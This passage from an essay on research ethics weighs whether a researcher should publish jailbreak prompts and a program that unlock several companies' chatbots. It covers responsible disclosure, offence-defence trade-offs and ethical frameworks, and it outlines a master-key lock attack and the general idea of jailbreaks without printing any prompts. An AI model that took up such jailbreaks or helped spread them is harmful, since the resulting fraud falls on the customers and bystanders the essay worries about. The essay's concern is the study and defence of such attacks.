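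A researcher who publishes prompts that unlock a small firm's chatbot, and names the firm, leaves a criminal far less work to do than one who shows only that a kind of safeguard fails. The more specific the help a researcher gives, the greater her share of the responsibility for what the criminal does with it.

Intent distinguishes a researcher from an accomplice, but it rarely helps to distinguish between honest researchers. Kaffee and colleagues define dual use as the malicious reuse of work that its makers developed without harmful intent, so none of the makers it covers meant harm. Mixed motives are more common than harmful intent. Pereira has a good reason if she names the small firm because its customers need to know. But if she names it because she is annoyed that it ignored her e-mails, she exposes those customers to more danger without a good reason.

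The most useful test may be whether safer wording was available, because Pereira can apply it without predicting what criminals will do. Suppose she could prove that the safeguards fail by getting the models to break a rule that is harmless to break, such as a ban on writing limericks, but she chooses to print detailed instructions for a burglary. The instructions help burglars a good deal and add little to the evidence about the safeguards. If someone gets hurt as a result, she has no good answer for them. She would have a much better answer if no safer version could prove the point.

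She and the thief wouldn't be the only ones responsible. The small firm sells an unsafe product and doesn't answer warnings, and the fourth company chose to release its model in a form it can't recall. Staying silent can also make her partly responsible. If someone else discovers the jailbreak and uses it, customers she could have warned may fairly ask why she didn't.

### The claim that someone else will publish anyway

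Researchers often defend a risky release by saying that if they don't publish, somebody else will. If they are right, withholding the work protects nobody and only gives a rival the credit.

The first of Hagendorff's two replies is that moral behaviour spreads by example, so a researcher who holds back encourages others to do the same. The studies he cites include one on the spread of solar panels and one on changes in diet. But nobody sees an unpublished paper the way people see panels on a neighbour's roof. If Pereira announces her restraint so that others can copy it, she creates an attention hazard. Scientists also lose credit when a rival publishes first, while householders face no such competition over solar panels.

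The evidence from machine learning is mixed. The makers of several programs for faking video kept their code private. But when OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the students wanted to show that withholding it was futile. Many researchers may not practise restraint at all. When Kaffee and colleagues surveyed people who work on language technology in 2022, 77% thought dual use was at least somewhat important to their research, yet 31.8% took no steps to prevent misuse. Only 48 people completed the survey, and they were probably more interested in the subject than most.

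His other reply is that nobody knows for certain that someone else will publish. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this uncertainty can matter. Suppose criminals with Pereira's program would commit ten frauds a month for two years, until companies replaced the affected models, for a total of 240. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance that a rival will release an equivalent program in six months, and that otherwise no one will. If Pereira does not publish, she prevents 60 frauds in the first six months. There is also a 20% chance that the program never appears, which would prevent another 180. On average, withholding the program prevents 60 + 0.2 × 180 = 96 frauds, or 40% of the total, even though a rival will probably publish.

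This reply weakens as the probability approaches certainty and the delay shortens. Hagendorff concedes that other institutes may make the same discovery at the same time, and that in many cases dangerous methods will eventually become more widely available. Pereira can't see her rivals' drafts, and because she wants to publish first, she may overestimate how close they are.

Such beliefs can also go out of date. Many physicists who worked on the atomic bomb feared that Hitler would get one first. Richard Feynman, one of them, later thought this fear had justified his joining the project. But, as Bostrom recounts, he also thought he had failed morally by not reconsidering once it was clear that Germany could be defeated without the bomb.

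Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should disregard the likelihood that someone else will. A researcher should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They offer this as a belief and don't argue for it, but its appeal is easy to see. If every team releases its jailbreaks because it expects the others to, each team's expectation is correct only because the others reason the same way, and they may all release programs that each would have preferred to see withheld.

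But Pereira doesn't control the field, and a rule that would work if everyone followed it may achieve nothing if only she does. Criminals outside the field won't follow it, however it is worded. Following it alone could even do harm. If she knew that a careless rival was about to release a similar program without warning any of the companies, she might protect more people by publishing a careful account first. The answer also depends on how she words the rule. "Never release a working jailbreak" and "never release a working jailbreak for a model that nobody can fix" would lead to different decisions about the programs that affect only the two large companies.

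The question is therefore better suited to a conference or professional body, which can get many researchers to act together, than to one student with a draft. But it does show a weakness in the excuse. If someone else would have done the same, Pereira may make less difference, but she is still responsible for what she does, just as a getaway driver is still guilty if the gang had another driver ready.

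The argument also weakens Pereira's reasons for publishing. If another team is about to publish the same paper, the public will soon get the same warning and loses little if she waits. So the argument can at most remove an objection to publishing, but it doesn't give her a reason to publish. And it covers only what the other team would release. If Pereira learns that a rival is about to describe the jailbreak in words, she adds little danger by doing the same, but she would add a great deal by releasing the program.

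## Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

The claim that someone else will publish anyway is an excuse for doing harm, and Pereira wouldn't need it if publishing her jailbreak made people safer. Many security researchers would expect it to make people safer, because they think defenders usually learn more from a published attack than criminals do. Whether they are right depends on who lacks the knowledge now and what each side could do with it.

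### The argument against secrecy

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers, argued that an army's cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals its design, so that only the key has to be secret. An army can change a key overnight, but it can't quickly replace a system that thousands of soldiers have learned to use. Claude Shannon, who founded the mathematical theory of communication, later told designers to assume that "the enemy knows the system being used".

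Security researchers criticize reliance on secrecy as "security by obscurity". Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) explain why in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, and draw lessons for AI companies that hide how they build their models. They accept that if a company has already built in every protection it knows of, hiding the design can help, because an attacker must first work it out. They object to relying on secrecy because it gives a company a false sense of security and deprives it of help from outsiders who would have found its mistakes.

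Programmers say that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology applies this idea when it chooses encryption standards. It requires competitors to publish full descriptions of their methods and invites everyone to attack them before anybody depends on the winner. But publication doesn't guarantee scrutiny. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who has pointed out that open code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix bugs promptly.

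All this is good advice for people who design systems, and it means the four companies in Pereira's case shouldn't count on criminals' ignorance. It doesn't settle whether she should publish once the systems have failed. Nobody can withdraw the fourth company's model, whereas the inventor of a broken cipher can withdraw it from a competition before anyone uses it.

Hall and colleagues also point out that a flaw exists whether or not anyone writes about it, so silence doesn't stop a criminal from finding it, and other designers can't avoid a mistake they have never heard of. They don't ask researchers to release every detail, though. They report that the security community generally prefers to release information in stages and expects a good attack paper to offer a repair or some other insight beyond the attack. They also admit that much of the community's reasoning exists only as folklore.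 Its preference for openness is based on decades of experience, which deserves respect, but not on a comparison of how many people were hurt when researchers published and when they didn't.

### Conditions under which disclosure helps

Soldiers learn a different rule, expressed in the American wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire set out to explain how both groups could be right about their own work. He asks separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases.

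| | Little help to attackers | Much help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Much help to defenders | Open-source software | Information sharing |
| Little help to defenders | Facts already in the public domain | Military secrets |

An army keeps the map of its landmines secret because the enemy would learn a great deal from it and readers' comments would hardly help the army. Secrecy also works best against a first attack. Soldiers who discover a minefield by walking into it can rarely try again, but someone attacking a firewall or a widely sold program can try thousands of times, learning from each failure and losing little. Swire concludes that secrecy protects such systems poorly.

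Chatbots are among the easiest systems to attack repeatedly, since an attacker only has to type another message. Hiding how a chatbot's safeguards work therefore probably gives little lasting protection. Still, some criminals might not find Pereira's jailbreak, because they can easily make many attempts without knowing what kind of attack to try.

According to Swire, advocates of open source assume that disclosure gives attackers little help, improves the design of defences, and spreads good defences to other people who need them. He thinks secrecy is more useful than they admit, because one or more of these assumptions often fails. Some exceptions are obvious, such as publishing a password or the combination to a safe. Pereira's prompts are uncomfortably close to a combination, except that the owner of a safe can change the lock, while the fourth company can't stop the prompts from working.

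On his account, disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many outside users, when nobody can reach the friendly ones without also reaching the others, and when no one has the authority to make them all adopt a fix. All three conditions hold for the people running copies of the fourth model. A public warning may be the only kind that reaches them, but it protects them only if they can act on it.

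Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, studied the similar choice of when a government should release information that terrorists could use. In their mathematical models, a government and a terrorist group both search for weak points, which the government wants to defend and the group wants to attack. Releasing information can speed up both searches. The government should often release it when the rest of society can use it better than the terrorists can.

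They distinguish general information, which people can analyse to find unknown weaknesses, from information about a known weakness in a particular target. General information can help in ways officials would never have foreseen. Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja used public data on fingerprint readers to study the system that checked visitors to the United States against a list of known terrorists. They found that a terrorist could get past it by making his fingerprints less clear, and that scanning more fingers from anyone with poor prints would work even against terrorists who knew exactly how the system operated. The officials in charge, who later adopted a version of this remedy, had never considered that anyone might cheat in this way, so they would not have known which outside experts to consult.

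Revealing a known weakness can help when the owner of the target has too little reason to protect it. Shapiro and Siegel give the example of a chemical plant whose owner would pay for repairs after an attack, but probably not for most of the neighbours' medical care. He therefore spends less on security than the neighbours would like. American power companies long kept few spares for certain large transformers, which can take months to replace. They began to take stockpiling seriously only after many published articles drew attention to the danger.

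This reasoning applies well to jailbreaks. Pereira's small firm loses little if its chatbot helps a criminal rob a stranger, but it might take the problem seriously if its customers threatened to leave.

This is a reason to name the firm, though, rather than to release the program. Shapiro and Siegel find that telling only a few people works better for a known weakness than for general information, because whoever knows about the weakness can warn the target's owner directly. But a private warning can't make the owner spend money. They report that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not require power plants to be able to withstand attacks with certain weapons, because the industry considered the defenses prohibitively expensive.

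### The factors on each side

Shevlane and Dafoe make the same comparison for scientific research in more detail. They use the term "offence-defence balance of knowledge" for whether published knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. Researchers can use their list of factors to assess a whole field or a single paper, or to compare ways of releasing that paper.

A paper doesn't help an attacker who would have obtained the knowledge without it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. The attacker might make the discovery himself or hear of it from other criminals, so one criminal's discovery can equip many others. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging by the most capable attackers. A foreign intelligence service may well be able to find Pereira's jailbreak unaided, but most people who would misuse it don't have an intelligence service's skills.

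Defenders may already know what a paper reports. Large companies can afford staff who look for jailbreaks full time, while a small firm may have nobody to do it. A warning is also less useful when the danger is obvious. Vendors would learn nothing new from a paper reporting only that chatbots can be jailbroken, but they need to know about a new method that works on four companies' models.

The balance also depends on how well each side can understand and apply what a paper contains. Criminals may never read it or may not understand it, and even if they do, they may lack something else the method requires, such as expensive computers. Another factor is how easily one side can use knowledge meant for the other. Plans for a uranium centrifuge help a country build a bomb but don't help anyone build a better bunker. Pereira's prompts are easy for defenders to use, since a company can test a new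 filter with them. Attackers can also use defensive work. If a researcher releases a program that detects attacks, criminals can practise against it until they get past it.

Shevlane and Dafoe then ask how many more people would look for a solution after publication. If Pereira tells only the vendors, only their own staff will work on the problem, and the small firm has nobody to do so. If she publishes, university researchers around the world may join in. This is one of the better arguments for publishing a description of the method, because those researchers can start from it even without her few hundred prompts.

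More people searching for a solution won't help if there isn't one. The weakness may be superficial, or it may be part of what makes the system useful. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody can patch and few would want to. Detection is a solution only if it is practical to run the detector and act on what it finds. For telephone fraud, that might mean monitoring everyone's calls and sometimes flagging ordinary conversations.

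A known fix may also not be worth adopting. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) considers models trained to resist altered inputs. Training one can take from 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, and the result is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose a normal model is right on 95% of ordinary inputs, and 1% of all its inputs are attacks that always succeed. If every mistake does equal harm, the resistant model has to be right at least 94.05% of the time to be worth having, even before counting the cost of training. A company that expects it to fall below that threshold has a sensible reason to leave a published flaw unrepaired. The answer changes if a successful attack does far more damage than an ordinary mistake, but much of that damage may fall on people other than the company.

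The last factor is how hard it is to distribute the fix. Distribution is easy for Pereira's two large companies but hard for the fourth, whose users would each have to install the fix. Software vendors have largely solved this problem with automatic updates, but the owner of a building with a bad lock has to pay someone to change it.

When the possible damage is greater, it matters more whether publication helps attackers or defenders, but the size of the damage doesn't change which side gains. A flaw in a website with a billion users deserves more attention than the same flaw in a small one, whether publication would help or hurt.

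Shevlane and Dafoe think these factors mean that publishing a flaw in ordinary software will often help defenders, at least after the vendor has had time to prepare a patch. Patches are usually easy to make and distribute, and attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does.

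They reached this conclusion mainly by thinking about people who use AI as a weapon, for example to write fake news or imitate a voice. Machine learning security research instead concerns attacks on the AI system itself, whose owner may be able to repair it. Jailbreaks belong partly to each category, because the flaw is in a company's product but the damage comes from what the product then helps someone do. Their pessimism therefore applies much better to the fourth company's model than to the large companies' models.

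Shevlane and Dafoe also deliberately leave out every benefit of openness except security. Publication advances science and contributes to economic growth. It lets people see what their research money has bought, and it gives outsiders some view of what happens inside AI laboratories. Shevlane and Dafoe say that these benefits may outweigh a loss of security, so their framework should be only one part of a decision about publishing. A researcher who finds that her paper helps attackers slightly more than defenders still has to weigh that harm against the other benefits of publishing.

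### The attackers who gain most

Publication most helps attackers who have enough skill to apply the knowledge but not enough to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". Less capable attackers can't use what they read, and more capable ones could have worked it out for themselves.

Publication helps attackers who can apply a discovery but could not have made it themselves, and the size of this group depends on the discovery. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made it, the group includes nearly everyone who can apply it, even some very able people. If the release includes a program that anyone can run, the group also includes attackers with almost no skill.

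Different parts of one release therefore help different people. Pereira's explanation of why her jailbreak works would mostly help skilled attackers who had not thought of it. They could then write the program themselves, so releasing it too would only save them some work. The program would mostly help criminals who couldn't have followed the explanation. But some defenders couldn't have followed it either, and the small firm would get much more from a ready-made test than from a technical paper.

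Publishing the information without the program therefore excludes less skilled attackers and defenders, and whether that is a good trade depends on how many there are of each. There are probably more unskilled criminals than unskilled vendors, and Pereira can offer to help the vendors individually. The protection may not last, because other people often write the code themselves when a paper is published without it.

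### The master-key attack

One of Shevlane and Dafoe's test cases comes from outside computing. Offices, schools and apartment buildings often use locks that open with either their own key or a master key that opens every door. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Labs, treated such a lock as a code to be broken. *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (Blaze, 2003) reported that anyone with one ordinary key and access to the lock it opened could make the master key. The method took little skill, a metal file and a few blank keys, and left no evidence.

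Blaze knew of no simple and completely effective defence short of giving up master keys. He first shared the details quietly with locksmiths, police and security specialists. He went public in January 2003 because there was evidence that the method was circulating among criminals and he thought a general warning would now do more good than harm.

Many locksmiths were furious. In an essay the same month, *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003), Blaze reported that most of their letters complained both that everybody already knew about the method and that it was far too dangerous to publish. He treated these complaints as contradictory, but both could be true if "everybody" meant locksmiths and a few experienced burglars, since publication could still inform thousands of other people with bad intentions.

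Shevlane and Dafoe's factors seem to weigh against publication in this case. The attack was easy to apply, and the main remedy was to replace locks by hand, door by door, all over the world. They see the dispute as a culture clash between a computer security researcher, who was used to flaws that vendors can patch, and locksmiths, who were not.

Blaze's best reply is that publication could help people who had not yet bought a lock. He had heard that the trade had known of the weakness for over fifty years without warning its customers. Designs that resisted the attack existed, but they had failed commercially, and customers who didn't know about the danger had no reason to prefer them. Publication could do little for a dormitory that had just installed vulnerable locks, though its owners could, for example, keep individual keys in a locked cabinet or give each floor a separate master key.

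Bram Cohen, replying to the essay, accepted that secrecy was a poor defence but objected that Blaze had not asked a single locksmith whether the attack was already known. He also asked whether Blaze had looked into what better locks cost to make, or how often burglars used each way of getting in. These questions matter because a new way to make a master key changes little if burglars kick doors down, and customers may not buy better locks, even after a warning, if they are very expensive. The case illustrates how to apply the factors, but it is poor evidence of what publication does, since neither Blaze nor the locksmiths offered a count of burglaries before and after the announcement.

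The fourth company's model is like the old locks: its current users may be unable to repair it, but people who haven't yet chosen a model can still pick another. Pereira can warn them without releasing her prompts. Blaze couldn't as easily warn people without revealing the method, because a locksmith or a burglar who knew the attack existed could probably work out how to do it.

### A break-even calculation

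The factors affect how much publication increases attacks and how much of the damage the resulting fixes prevent. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how these two quantities combine.

Suppose criminals would cause a loss of 100 by exploiting a flaw if nobody published it. Publication raises the number of attacks by a share *g*, and it prompts fixes that remove a share *f* of the damage those attacks would do. The loss becomes:

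100 × (1 + *g*) × (1 − *f*)

Publication makes people safer if the result is below 100, which happens when (1 + *g*)(1 − *f*) is less than 1 or, equivalently, when *f* is greater than *g* / (1 + *g*).

If publication raises attacks by half (*g* = 0.5), the fixes must remove more than a third of the damage for publication to reduce the total loss. A loss of 100 falls to 15 if the fixes remove 90% of the damage, but rises to 120 if they remove only 20%. If attacks double, the fixes must remove more than half of the damage, and if attacks increase tenfold, more than 90%. Without any fix, even a small increase in attacks leaves people worse off.

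Publishing Pereira's jailbreak can reduce the total loss while increasing the loss for some people. Suppose the original loss is 100, half from the large companies' models, where fixes remove 90%, and half from the fourth company's model, where they remove 20%. If attacks increase by half, the first part falls from 50 to 7.5 and the second rises from 50 to 60. The total falls to 67.5, so publication helps on balance, but it leaves the people harmed through the fourth model worse off.

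Fixes also take time. Suppose the loss of 100 would have been spread evenly over two years, and a fix that removes 90% arrives three months after publication. The loss is then about 32 instead of 15, because criminals can use the method against unfixed systems for three months.

Most importantly, *f* should include only the fixes that wouldn't have happened without publication. If the vendor would have made the same 90% fix after a private warning, without any more criminals being alerted, the loss would have been 10, and publishing first made things worse. Public pressure counts as a benefit only when the vendor would otherwise have done less or taken longer.

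### Evidence on how fast vendors respond

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, tried to measure how much pressure disclosure puts on vendors to patch. They combined records of software flaws from SecurityFocus, a security website, and CERT/CC, an American centre that receives reports of flaws and passes them on to vendors. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe flaws faster than minor ones. They also patched faster when a report had gone through CERT/CC, perhaps because CERT/CC had better contacts with them and its analysis made the reports more useful.

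That last result is relevant to anyone whose e-mails go unanswered, as Pereira's did, because a trusted intermediary may achieve some of the effect of publicity without alerting criminals.

A later reanalysis on the blog Shape of Code (2016) used the team's data on flaws from 2001 to 2003 to plot how long publicly and privately disclosed flaws went unpatched. Its author questioned what he called a popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. The plot can mislead if the two groups differ in other ways, for instance if the publicly disclosed flaws were harder to fix. But the disagreement is a good reason not to treat 29 days as settled, even for software of that period.

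Even if Arora and colleagues' estimate of how much publicity speeds up patching is correct, whether a faster patch makes users safer depends on what attackers do in the meantime. Suppose a vendor would take 60 days (an invented figure) to patch a secret flaw and 31 days to patch a public one. Publicity then reduces the total number of attacks before the patch only if the daily number is less than about 1.9 times what it would have been in secret. Their result doesn't measure how much publicity speeds up attackers.

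The result also concerns ordinary software, not chatbots. A vendor that trains its chatbot to refuse Pereira's prompts may leave it open to slightly different ones, so companies might respond to a published jailbreak as quickly as to a published software flaw and still prevent much less damage.

### Evidence on what attackers use

Criminals can't gain much from research they don't use. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for signs of published methods in attacks on a working system. The gradient in the title is a calculation that shows which small changes to an input would most alter a model's answer, and many academic attacks depend on it.

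The team studied a security company's detector for phishing web pages, which imitate a real company's site to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave inconclusive results for 9,174 pages. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that someone might have altered to evade the detector, then studied those closely.

Apruzzese and colleagues found that the criminals had used simple tricks. They had changed the style of the company's name on 25 of the pages, blurred the logo on 23, and cropped the image on 20. Phishers have used similar tricks for decades to defeat software that reads text from pictures. The researchers concluded that the criminals probably had not computed any gradients, though they conceded that nobody could be certain without asking the criminals.

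A greater limitation is that they looked only at pages the detector couldn't classify with high confidence. If a criminal had altered a page so well that the detector passed it with high confidence, the analysts would never have seen it. The study therefore can't establish that sophisticated attacks were rare, only that simple tricks were common among the uncertain cases.

Other evidence in the same paper fits the idea that criminals prefer attacks that take few resources. The team searched more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in the AI Incident Database and found only 2 results for "evasion" and 6 for "adversarial machine learning". They also quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued that building a tool that can produce many varied attacks without an obvious common pattern takes more resources than the mathematics.

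If Berlin is right, an academic paper helps criminals more when it comes with a well-made tool than when it only describes a method, because the tool takes more work to produce. Of the 88 papers on attacking and defending machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 51% came with public code. Much of that code was probably far from a usable criminal tool, since only 20% of the papers included experiments on real machine learning systems.

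Skilled attackers may also manage well without published research. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely, including one person working alone who needed 12 days. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to use a standard academic technique: building a copy of the detector by querying it many times. They dropped this plan because the rules rewarded making few queries, and relied instead on their detailed knowledge of how web pages work. Real criminals have different resources to conserve, but they will also take those into account when choosing a method.

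This evidence is not very reassuring about jailbreaks. The phishing pages date from before the release of ChatGPT, when academic attacks required mathematics, programming and often a copy of the target model. A jailbreak can be a paragraph of English that the user pastes into a chat window. Criminals who wouldn't compute a gradient to disguise a logo might well copy a paragraph, since the study found them using similarly simple tricks.

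Neither the patching studies nor the phishing study measures how many attacks happened because a researcher published something. Measuring that would require comparing the number of attacks on published flaws with the number on similar flaws that researchers kept private. It would also require checking whether the attacks harmed anyone, because an attempted jailbreak that produces a useless answer hurts nobody.

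Large AI companies could use their own records to help measure whether publishing a jailbreak leads to more attacks. They could count the requests containing its wording before and after the paper appeared, and compare the change with that for jailbreaks that researchers had reported only to them. Outsiders would need a way to check the count, since a company that dislikes embarrassing papers would have an interest in finding that they cause attacks. Companies could not count requests to copies of a model that run on other people's computers.

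## Weighing freedom against harm: consequences, duties and precaution

Even if Pereira knew exactly how many attacks her paper would cause and prevent, people could still disagree about whether she should publish it. Some judge an act by its results, while others think she owes people certain things whatever the results, such as the truth about a product they rely on. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) presents invented cases in which these two approaches lead to opposite decisions. The cases are modelled on the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley from a track where it will kill five people to one where it will kill one.

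### A flaw that nobody will exploit

In their case on disclosing a flaw, a company makes the only medical implant of its kind, which lengthens a patient's life by ten years on average. The company then goes bankrupt. About 85,000 people in the United States have the device, and doctors keep implanting the leftover stock. Researchers find a security flaw that could seriously injure patients, and nobody can repair it because the company no longer exists to update the software.

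Kohno and colleagues imagine researchers who find a flaw in an implanted medical device. To rule out the usual arguments about disclosure, they assume that nobody will ever exploit the flaw, even if it becomes public, and that other engineers would learn nothing from it. The researchers can't tell only doctors, because a secret shared so widely would leak, so they must tell everyone or no one. If they tell everyone, some patients will refuse the device or have it removed, and will lose years of life. Others will keep it and live in fear, and most patients would rather not have known.

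A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would stay silent. Kohno and colleagues apply utilitarianism, the kind of consequentialism that counts people's well-being, and reach the same answer whether well-being means happiness, getting what one prefers, or objective goods such as health. Disclosure would make patients less happy, go against what most of them want and shorten some of their lives, and it would prevent no attacks.

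A deontologist, who judges acts by duties and rights, would disclose the flaw. Patients have a right to decide what goes into their own bodies, and they can't exercise that right without knowing about the flaw. The researchers may not make the decision for them by hiding it, even if most patients would prefer that.

Kohno and colleagues acknowledge that both verdicts depend on simplifications. Their utilitarian analysis judges the single act by its results. A utilitarian who instead asks which general rule would do the most good might favour disclosure, since patients who learned that researchers hid flaws might lose trust in all implants. Kohno and colleagues also treat rights as absolute, which many deontologists don't. And if criminals might exploit the flaw after all, a deontologist would have to consider the rights of the patients they would injure, and so, like the utilitarian, would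 need to predict what attackers will do.

A concern for duty does not always favour openness either. In another of their cases, thieves steal a recruitment company's records and post them online. Researchers could use the records to find out whether the company's AI system discriminates against applicants, but many applicants have asked everyone to delete them. A consequentialist would study the records, but a deontologist would not. In a third case, a conference reviewer reads a confidential paper about a serious flaw in her own employer's product. A consequentialist would have her warn the employer to protect millions of users, while a deontologist would have her keep her promise of confidentiality.

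A deontologist would ask what Pereira owes to whom. She arguably owes the small firm's customers the news that its chatbot helps with crimes, because they are deciding whether to rely on it. She also owes something to the bystanders whom criminals might rob. If she released her program to frighten the firm into action, and accepted that some people would lose their savings in the meantime, she would be using those people as a means of pressuring the firm. Immanuel Kant, the philosopher whose ethics Kohno and colleagues draw on, held that nobody may treat a person purely as a means.

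A consequentialist would probably reach a similar decision for a different reason, which is that the finding helps customers a good deal and criminals very little, while the program could do much more damage. The two theories conflict in the implant case partly because the researchers must disclose everything or nothing, whereas Pereira can publish the finding and withhold the program.

### How a few facts can change the decision

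Kohno and colleagues also wrote a series of disclosure cases that differ in only a few facts. In the basic version, a company starts fixing a flaw as soon as it hears of it, and needs six months to finish. Attackers would take a year to find the flaw themselves, but only three months to exploit it once it was public. In the next version, the company ignores private warnings and sues researchers to stop them from publishing. It starts fixing the flaw only when the flaw becomes public or attacks begin.

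| How the company behaves | Whom the researchers tell first | Attacks begin | Fix arrives | Users exposed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes flaws promptly | The company | Month 12 | Month 6 | 0 months |
| Fixes flaws promptly | The public | Month 3 | Month 6 | 3 months |
| Ignores warnings and sues | The company | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| Ignores warnings and sues | The public | Month 3 | Month 6 | 3 months |

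Kohno and colleagues find that consequentialist and duty-based ethics both favour telling the company first if it is prompt. If the company is slow, the same consequentialist values favour going public. Someone who believes in a duty to warn companies would have to ask what the duty is for. If its purpose is to protect users, it hardly applies to a company that will leave them exposed for twice as long.

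Researchers rarely know which kind of company they are dealing with. In other versions of the case, they know only that companies in the same industry tend to sue, or they don't know when attackers will appear. The small firm Pereira contacted hasn't answered her e-mails, which could mean that it doesn't care or that nobody reads them.

In two other versions, the company would fix the flaw at once but also sue, delaying publication for three years. The delay does little harm to researchers who are tenured professors. But if the paper is the last part of a student's doctorate, she must either give up a job she has accepted and stay at university, or leave without the degree. Users are equally safe in both versions if the researchers warn the company. A consequentialist would count the student's loss, but for a product with many users, three months of exposure to attack would normally outweigh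 it.

Pereira is also a doctoral student, so she has a personal reason to believe that publishing soon is right. Kohno and colleagues recommend that researchers list their own interests in a decision before they analyse it. They also warn against choosing an outcome and then looking for a theory to support it, as anyone could in the implant case.

### The Menlo Report

Security researchers who want written guidance usually turn to the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It adapts the Belmont Report, American guidance from the 1970s on research with human subjects, to research on computers and networks. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, list its four principles and explain what they looked for under each:

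- respect for persons: informed consent and protection for vulnerable people
- beneficence: a balance of risks and benefits, and confidentiality
- justice: fairness, including fair pay for people who take part
- respect for law and public interest: compliance with laws and regulations

Much of this applies better to experiments than to publication. A researcher who runs an experiment on volunteers knows who they are, can ask for their consent, and can stop if something goes wrong. Pereira can't ask future fraud victims for consent, because neither she nor they know who they will be. She also can't stop a program from spreading once strangers have copied it. University ethics boards may not help, because many consider only research on human subjects, and her jailbreak study has none.

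Kohno and colleagues point out that the Menlo principles extend to people who take no part in the research, so Pereira can apply them to publication. Respect for persons would mean giving the small firm's customers enough information to make their own choice. Justice would mean asking who bears the risk. If she releases the program, she gets credit and other researchers get useful code, but most of the risk falls on people who get neither.

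In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) connect the principles to publication more directly. They link the principle of respect for law and public interest to reporting flaws to vendors, and both that principle and beneficence to the conditions under which researchers release code.

The principles can conflict, as in the implant case, where respect for persons favours disclosure and beneficence favours silence. Kohno and colleagues say that anyone working from a list of principles needs rules about which takes priority. Sri Ramulu and colleagues recommend the Menlo Report as a starting point but criticise it for lacking actionable guidance. The Department of Homeland Security has since archived the report without replacing it.

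### Precaution

Since Pereira can't predict what criminals will do, she might adopt a rule that doesn't require a prediction. Under a strict rule of precaution, nobody should do something that might cause serious harm until there is good evidence that it is safe.

The Montréal Declaration, a 2018 set of principles for responsible AI, contains a milder rule, that it is prudent to restrict publication when misuse would endanger public health or safety and "has a high probability of occurrence". *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) quotes this rule beside another of the declaration's principles, that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all".

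The two versions would lead Pereira to different decisions. Under the strict rule she would withhold the program, the prompts and probably the description too, since a skilled reader could rebuild the program from it. Under the Montréal version she would withhold the program if the crimes it helps with endanger people's safety, because somebody will very likely misuse a free tool that works. She could publish the finding alone, which gives a criminal almost nothing to use.

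The main objection to precaution is that it ignores the harm silence can cause. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, argue that security researchers must consider the harm of not doing a study as well as the harm of doing it, and the same applies to publishing one. If Pereira says nothing, someone else may find the jailbreak and use it against people nobody warned. She can't show that this is unlikely, so the strict rule forbids silence for the same reason it forbids publication. Whittlestone and Ovadya also mention a slower harm, that less openness could leave a few wealthy research groups and countries with too much control over AI.

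Defenders of precaution can reply that the two mistakes differ, because Pereira can publish next month what she withholds today but can't recall what she has published. This is a good reason to hesitate, especially over the program. But withholding a paper can also do permanent damage. A pensioner robbed during that month, by a thief who found the jailbreak independently, gets nothing back when the paper appears. The reply also applies equally next month and the month after, so it could justify never publishing.

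Precaution therefore makes most sense for material that few people need. Keeping a few hundred prompts private inconveniences some researchers, but withholding the finding itself would leave every customer of four companies without a warning.

### Proportionality

Under a rule of proportionality, a restriction on publication should be no greater than the danger justifies. The UN Committee applies a test of this kind to governments that want to restrict science, and Pereira could apply it to herself. She would then withhold only what she needs to, and impose only as much risk on others as her paper's purpose requires. Whittlestone and Ovadya quote a 2019 statement in which Google described a similar review of its own research, which considered the scale of the benefit against the downside, how unique the work was, and what could reduce the risk.

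Unlike precaution, this rule takes account of the harm caused by not publishing. The main objection is that it requires estimates nobody has, which is also a problem for the break-even calculation. Suppose Pereira guesses that releasing everything would cause between 10 and 500 extra frauds, and would prevent between 50 and 300 by prompting companies to fix their models. (These numbers, like those that follow, are invented.) The net effect could be anywhere from 290 fewer frauds to 450 more. If she badly wants to publish, she can choose figures from the favourable end of each range and present the result as a careful assessment.

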